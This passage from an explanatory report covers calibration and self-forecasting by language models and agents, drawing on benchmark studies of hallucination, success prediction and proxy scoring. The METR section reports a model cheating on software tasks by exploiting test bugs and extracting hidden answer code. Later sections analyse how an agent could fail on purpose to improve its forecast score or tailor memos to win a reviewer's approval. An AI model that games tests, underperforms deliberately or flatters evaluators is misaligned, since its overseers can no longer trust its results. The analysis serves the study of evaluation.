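where p is the chance that the answer is right, m is the average probability that readers take from the wording, and lower is better. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, wording that conveys 90% scores 0.50 and wording that conveys 75% scores 0.30. A writer who wanted the best score would therefore understate the confidence. The reductions in calibration error don't depend on this score.

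### Error rates in long conversations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often leading commercial models make mistakes in long answers, which none of the experiments above shows. Its questions covered law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. To limit the cost, the researchers used 500 of the benchmark's 950 opening questions. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim. In the first three subjects, the researchers checked up to five claims from each reply, and a claim failed if its source didn't exist or didn't fully support it. In programming, a whole reply failed if it contained even one invented package or function.

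| Developer | Average failure rate over the four subjects |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 nano 85%, GPT-5 mini 76%, GPT-5 72%, GPT-5 with reasoning 65%, GPT-5.2 59%, GPT-5.2 with reasoning 54%, the same with web search 38% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 66%, Claude Opus 4.5 60%, the same with web search 30% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 62% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 76%, the same with reasoning 77% |
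| Others | GLM-4.7 77%, Kimi K2 80% |

All these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The rates also come from hard questions and a strict citation rule, which fails a true claim if its source doesn't support it. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models have error rates of around 1% even without web search. GPT-5 mini judged the claims, with access to the full sources. On 10 replies about research papers, it agreed with two human checkers 88% of the time about whether a source supported the claim. The humans agreed with each other 93% of the time.

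Web search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources, but they still often cited real sources that didn't support their claims. On research questions, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% to 7%, and the share that the source didn't support fell from 84% to 30%.

Failures became more common in later turns, except in programming. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later.

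Fan and colleagues also suggest that longer, more detailed answers create more opportunities for error, as an explanation of why extra reasoning doesn't always help. That is true of the number of errors if the failure rate stays the same. With a 30% failure rate and independent claims, a reply with five claims has an 83% chance of containing at least one failure, and a reply with ten has a 97% chance. But their results don't show that longer answers have a higher failure rate. On the legal questions, they varied how much reasoning two models did:

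| Model and reasoning effort | Claims checked | Failure rate | Approximate number of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 46% | 550 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 45% | 650 |
| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 46% | 590 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 26% | 380 |

With more reasoning, Opus 4.5 made more checkable claims and more errors, but its error rate stayed almost the same, while GPT-5.2 made more claims and fewer errors.

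HalluHard doesn't collect probabilities, so it can't show whether the models could identify their doubtful claims, but its results provide a baseline for testing this. Assigning 70% to every cited claim from Opus 4.5 with web search would give a Brier score of about 0.21. The model's own confidences would need a lower score to improve on that.

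## Agent tasks and work graded by judgment

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools to open files, run commands or search the web. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in a program, and asks a chatbot for a memo on whether to open an office in Brazil. Neither the repair nor the memo is a forecast. The memo may contain claims that a researcher could score one at a time, as with a biography, but those scores wouldn't show whether the memo is useful as a whole. However, a model can give a probability that the repair will pass the project's tests, or that the head of strategy will accept the memo. Both events have yes-or-no outcomes, so the company can score the probability once the tests have run or the head of strategy has decided.

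### Agents that predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, which asks for changes to existing programs and checks them with hidden tests. The average task requires changing 107 lines across four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and for each attempt a second agent built on the same model forecast whether the change would pass. The forecasting agent could read the project's files but couldn't alter the change or see the test results.

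The agent made one forecast before the work began and another after seeing the finished repair. In a variant of the second forecast, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before forecasting. The bottom row of the table follows from the success rates.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
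| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score, before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score, after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that an agent would get by answering 50% every time. Faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro probably account for part of the overconfidence, but Gemini's overconfidence is too large for them to be the main cause. The best models now pass about 80% of these tasks, so a newer model could keep forecasting 75% every time and look well calibrated.

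Seeing the finished repair didn't help much. Before the work, the forecast was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 53% to 64% of the time, depending on the model. Afterward, it was higher 51% to 58% of the time. With as few as 22 successes per model, this drop may be due to chance, but one example shows how seeing the repair could make forecasts worse. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The agent first forecast 45% because it wasn't sure of the setting's exact name in the underlying software. After reading a tidy-looking repair, it forecast 82%, but the repair failed.

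Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by about the same amount on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points). This improves calibration when most attempts fail, but it doesn't make the forecasts better at distinguishing failures from successes. Kaddour and colleagues got a lower calibration error for this model, 0.01 against 0.30, by adjusting its ordinary forecasts with a formula fitted to the results. Looking for bugs lowered the other two models' forecasts more on failures than on successes, as a useful check should, but neither difference was statistically significant.

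The researchers also asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%. The model looked fairly well calibrated at the halfway point, mainly because its falling average was passing close to the true success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell more on tasks that the agent went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

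*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found a different pattern. The researchers gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks from the older SWE-bench Verified, allowed up to 70 tool calls per task, and asked for a forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly grew confident on tasks they would solve, but their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, so their forecasts best distinguished the two groups of tasks in the early steps. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

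The two studies used different Claude models. The first had a separate agent inspect the work, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion, while the second had the working agent report on itself. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. They had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

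More recent models are better calibrated on some tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, asking each for its confidence after it finished a task. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web and working with files, calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was even underconfident. But the models' stated confidence became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On τ-bench, where an agent handles airline customers' requests, all the models were badly overconfident.

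The τ-bench results cover only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Rabanser and colleagues found much better calibration on those 26 tasks than on the full set, as expected if faulty answer keys make calibration look worse.

### Deciding whether to take a job

An agent that can forecast its own success should be able to turn down work it would get wrong. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts, each to solve one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a failure, so it should accept whenever its chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepts every contract therefore earns nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract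 offered.

The models received the results of their earlier contracts, yet all of them kept forecasting success rates above 50%. Their decisions fitted their forecasts fairly well, allowing for some risk aversion, so the losses came mostly from errors in the forecasts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

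Sonnet 3.5 improved by accepting fewer contracts, without getting better at telling easy tasks from hard ones. Its forecasts had been somewhat informative from the start, but it had been accepting too many contracts to benefit from them. A Brier score of its stated probabilities would have missed much of this improvement, because its decisions changed far more than those probabilities did.

### One success in five, or five in five

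Answer frequency doesn't work well for programs, because two correct repairs may share almost no lines. Researchers instead run the tests on every attempt and count the passes. This count measures success, but only someone who has the tests can make it.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

at least one success in k attempts: 1 − (1 − p)^k

success in all k attempts: p^k

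Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, pass@5 is 0.998 and pass^5 is 0.168. A forecast of 70% is right for one attempt, but as a forecast that all five will succeed it has an expected Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.14 for the correct forecast of 16.8%.

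Which figure matters depends on the job. A programmer who can test five repairs and keep one that works needs only one success. An airline that uses an agent to handle the same request from five customers needs all five attempts to succeed, and it can't undo the refunds that the agent gets wrong.

The average success rate alone doesn't determine either figure. These three agents all succeed on 70% of their attempts:

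| Agent | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% chance on every task | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 90% chance on half the tasks, 50% on the rest | 98.4% | 31.1% |
| Always solves 70% of tasks, never solves the rest | 70% | 70% |

A researcher therefore has to repeat each task rather than apply the formulas to an overall average. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. They set the randomness of the models' output to zero where they could, and results still varied, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. They measure how repeatable the outcome is with

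outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2s − 1)²

where s is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs of a task succeed or all fail, so an agent that never solves anything is perfectly consistent. Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. A task that an agent solves half the time should score 0, but the average score from five runs is 0.2, because five coin tosses never split evenly. Even with this help, the models' scores were only modest, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

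### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of repeated attempts into a systematic part and a varying part. For a single software test that an agent passes with probability p, the average squared distance from a pass is 1 − p, and

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the systematic part, which statisticians call squared bias, and the second is the variance. Suppose that one agent passes every test 60% of the time, while another always passes six tests out of ten and always fails the other four:

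| | Total error | Systematic part | Varying part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% chance on every test | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Always the same six out of ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The varying part, p(1 − p), is also the lowest expected Brier score anyone can get by forecasting the test result before the attempt. A forecaster who knew the second agent perfectly could score 0, but one who knew the first agent equally well could expect no better than 0.24. Systematic failures are therefore easier to forecast, though they may be harder to fix. Someone who sees the finished work can in principle score better than p(1 − p) by identifying which attempts went wrong.

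Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per task, from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. On SWE-bench, the varying part made up a larger share of the error on tasks that took more actions. Because harder tasks take more actions, the researchers also split the attempts at each task at the median number of actions and compared the two halves. The longer attempts again had a larger varying share, although the two halves had similar scores. This suggests that even a well-informed forecaster will find it hard to predict whether a particular long attempt will succeed.

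Averaging several answers reduces only the part of the error that varies between them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the systematic part stayed the same. They point out that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

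### What counts as a pass

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the agent can run.

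The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
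| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The result also depends on how many of the cheating attempts METR detected, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

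How researchers count cheating also changes a calibration result. For example, an agent might forecast an 80% chance of passing before each of 100 attempts, then pass 50 honestly, pass 20 by cheating and fail 30. It is overconfident by 30 points if cheating counts as failure, by 17.5 points if the researchers discard those attempts, and by 10 points if cheating counts as success. Its Brier scores in these three cases are 0.34, 0.265 and 0.22, respectively.

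Which of these scores is correct depends on what the 80% refers to. An agent that plans to copy the expected answer could honestly give 95% to "my submission will pass the tests" and 5% to "I will solve the task by permitted means". The researcher has to choose one of these events and tell the agent before the attempt. Discarding the cheating attempts is the riskiest choice for a forecast score, because an agent could then remove its hardest tasks from the average by cheating on them.

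### Outcomes that the forecaster can change

An agent can influence the outcome of its own forecast by cheating or by doing worse on purpose. Suppose an agent forecasts a 30% chance of success and then discovers an easy solution. If only its Brier score matters, it should abandon the task, because failure scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, success scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and lower is better. Failing gives the better score whenever the forecast was below 50%. Adding credit for success, as RLCR does for correct answers, removes this incentive.

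The timing of the forecast matters too. Once an agent has handed in its work, it can no longer change the result, just as a weather forecaster can't change the weather. Barkan and colleagues' agents made most of their forecasts while still working. Those forecasts are still useful for deciding whether to stop an attempt, and the models had no obvious reason to make them come true. But if a developer trained an agent on such scores, a good score could mean either that the agent forecast well or that it steered its work toward the forecast.

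People who read the forecast can also change the outcome. If an agent gives its repair a 20% chance of passing, a programmer may check the code, correct it and submit a version that passes. The forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.64, although it was a useful warning. Or the programmer may drop the task, leaving no outcome to score. If people run only the tasks with forecasts above 70%, they can't check whether the lower forecasts were right.

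A researcher can avoid most of these problems by having a separate agent make the forecast, as Kaddour and colleagues did, and by keeping the forecast hidden until the tests have run. To check the low forecasts, the researcher also has to run some of the tasks that the agent would decline. In the contracts experiment, the forecasts could be compared with what the model was able to do, even on jobs it had declined.

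### Forecasting a reviewer's verdict

Kaddour and colleagues note that calibration becomes ill-defined for writing and design, where success is a matter of subjective judgment. Giving the memo about Brazil a 70% chance of being good has this problem, because no test can settle whether the memo is good. Forecasting whether the head of strategy will approve it for the board by Friday avoids the problem, because her decision settles the question.

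The forecast has to specify who decides and which outcome is being predicted. If each of three reviewers independently has a 60% chance of accepting a memo, the chance that one named reviewer accepts it is 60%, the chance that a majority does is 65%, and the chance that all three do is 22%. The reviewer also shouldn't see the forecast before deciding, because a memo labeled "95% likely to be approved" may persuade her to approve it, and the forecast would then have helped make itself come true.

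With these precautions, the verdict is an outcome like any other, and a model can be well calibrated about it. The score then shows how well the model predicts approval, which is different from being right. Suppose that the memo recommends a plan that will either succeed or fail, and that the reviewer accepts 80% of memos whose plan would succeed and 60% of those whose plan would fail. If the plan has a chance p of succeeding, the honest forecast of acceptance, as with any fallible grader, is

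0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p

A model that is certain the plan will fail should still forecast a 60% chance of approval. If it does so every time, it will be perfectly calibrated about the reviewer while recommending plans it expects to fail. The forecasts also range only from 60% to 80%, so a reader who doesn't know the reviewer's habits could easily take 60% as mild support for the plan.

Training on verdicts can make this worse. A reward that combines approval with an accurate forecast of approval encourages the model to write memos that the reviewer likes. If she prefers confident prose and short lists of risks, the model can increase its reward by supplying them, and its forecasts of her approval will stay calibrated as the memos get worse.

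### Scoring against a stand-in for the outcome

The company would rather know whether the plan will work than whether the reviewer will approve it, but finding out may take years. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied scoring a forecast immediately against a proxy, a number that stands in for the outcome. For the memo, the proxy might be a panel of experts' estimate of the probability that the plan will succeed.

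Write q for the model's forecast and z for the proxy. The expected squared gap between them is

average of (q − z)² = (q − average of z)² + variance of z

The model's report affects only the first term on the right, so the best report is the proxy's expected value. This equals the true probability p only if the proxy averages p. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the squared-error rule is strictly proper for a proxy exactly when this condition holds for every value of p. The proxy can be noisy, and no single value of it has to equal p. For example, an ordinary outcome of 1 or 0 averages p, but doesn't equal p unless the event is certain or impossible.

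The condition fails if the experts are too optimistic. When a plan has a 50% chance of success and the panel's estimates for such plans average 70%, an honest answer of 50% scores 0.04 worse than an answer of 70%. The condition can also fail when the experts' errors cancel out over many memos. If half of all plans succeed, a panel that says 50% about every plan is right on average, but a model scored against it does best by answering 50% every time, even when its own estimates would be more accurate than the panel's.

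A reviewer's yes or no can also serve as a proxy if someone has measured how often she accepts good and bad plans. If she accepts 80% of good plans and 60% of bad ones, the researcher would count an acceptance as (1 − 0.6)/0.2 = 2 and a rejection as (0 − 0.6)/0.2 = −3. For a plan with a 50% chance of success, the chance of acceptance is 70%, so the average is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, which matches the plan's chance of success. But values of 2 and −3 vary far more than outcomes of 1 and 0, so it takes many more memos to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. The two rates also have to stay the same, and they won't if the model learns to write memos that get bad plans accepted.

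Witkowski and colleagues built their own proxy from other people's forecasts. They used a geopolitical forecasting tournament, with 426 forecasters and 98 questions after filtering. For each question, they took the average forecast m and moved it away from 50% with the formula

z = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

which turns an average of 70% into about 84%. Averages of many partly informed forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, and this adjustment had worked well in earlier seasons. The resulting scores predicted which forecasters would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on the real outcomes did.

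They acknowledge that any such proxy will be slightly biased in practice. The bias could be larger for language models, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistaken view of Brazil, and a model that knew better would then score worse for disagreeing. The forecasters can also all score well without knowing anything. If every model answers 50%, the formula gives a proxy of 50% and they all get a perfect score. The same happens if they all answer 100%. In a large group where the others said 50%, a model that reported its actual estimate of 70% would score 0.04 worse than they did.
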